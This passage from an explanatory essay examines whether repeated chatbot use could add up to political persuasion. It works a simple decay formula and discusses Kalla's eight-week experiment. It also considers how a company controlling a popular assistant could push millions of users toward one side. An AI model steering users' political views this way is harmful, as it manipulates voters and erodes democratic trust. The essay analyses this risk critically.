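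In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon also argues that AI is unlikely to change election results much in the near future. He is more worried that it will steadily erode trust in institutions, an effect that experiments on opinion change are not designed to detect.

### Repeated use and control of the model

The main reply to the sceptics is that people increasingly choose to use chatbots, so whoever controls a popular one does not need to compete for attention. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that friends and partners probably influence people far more than campaigns do, because people spend so much time with them. An AI that people talk to for hours could therefore have a large influence without being exceptionally persuasive.

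Whether repetition adds up depends on how quickly each effect fades. If every exposure adds e points and a share r of the total survives until the next one, the shift eventually levels off at:

long-run shift = e ÷ (1 − r)

If each exposure adds 1 point and 40% of the effect remains after each month, one exposure a month produces a shift that levels off at about 1.7 points. With one exposure a week, about 80% remains at the next exposure, and the shift levels off at 4.9 points. These figures hold only if the tenth argument works as well as the first, which is unlikely when people have heard it before. In the quiz experiment, Claude's influence shrank as people kept talking with it.

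Kalla's experiment is the most direct test of repeated use so far, and it found almost no effect after eight weeks. This is evidence against effects building up quickly when a chatbot has to wait for the user to raise the topic. It does not show whether they build up over several years, or on a subject that a person discusses every day.

Who controls the model could matter even if its effect on each person is small. A shift of 1 percentage point among 10 million voters is 100,000 people, enough to decide a close election. Kalla's estimate of 1 point may be due to chance, however. His chatbot argued against whatever each user believed, so its effects on supporters and opponents of the policy would partly cancel out, whereas a company that wanted to help one side would push everyone in the same direction.

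Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that giving all campaigns equal access to the best models would not remove this power, because the companies that build the models could still decide which positions they will argue for. They also describe a more hopeful possibility, that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. But a charity would still have to get people to talk to even an excellent chatbot, while the company behind a popular assistant already has many users.
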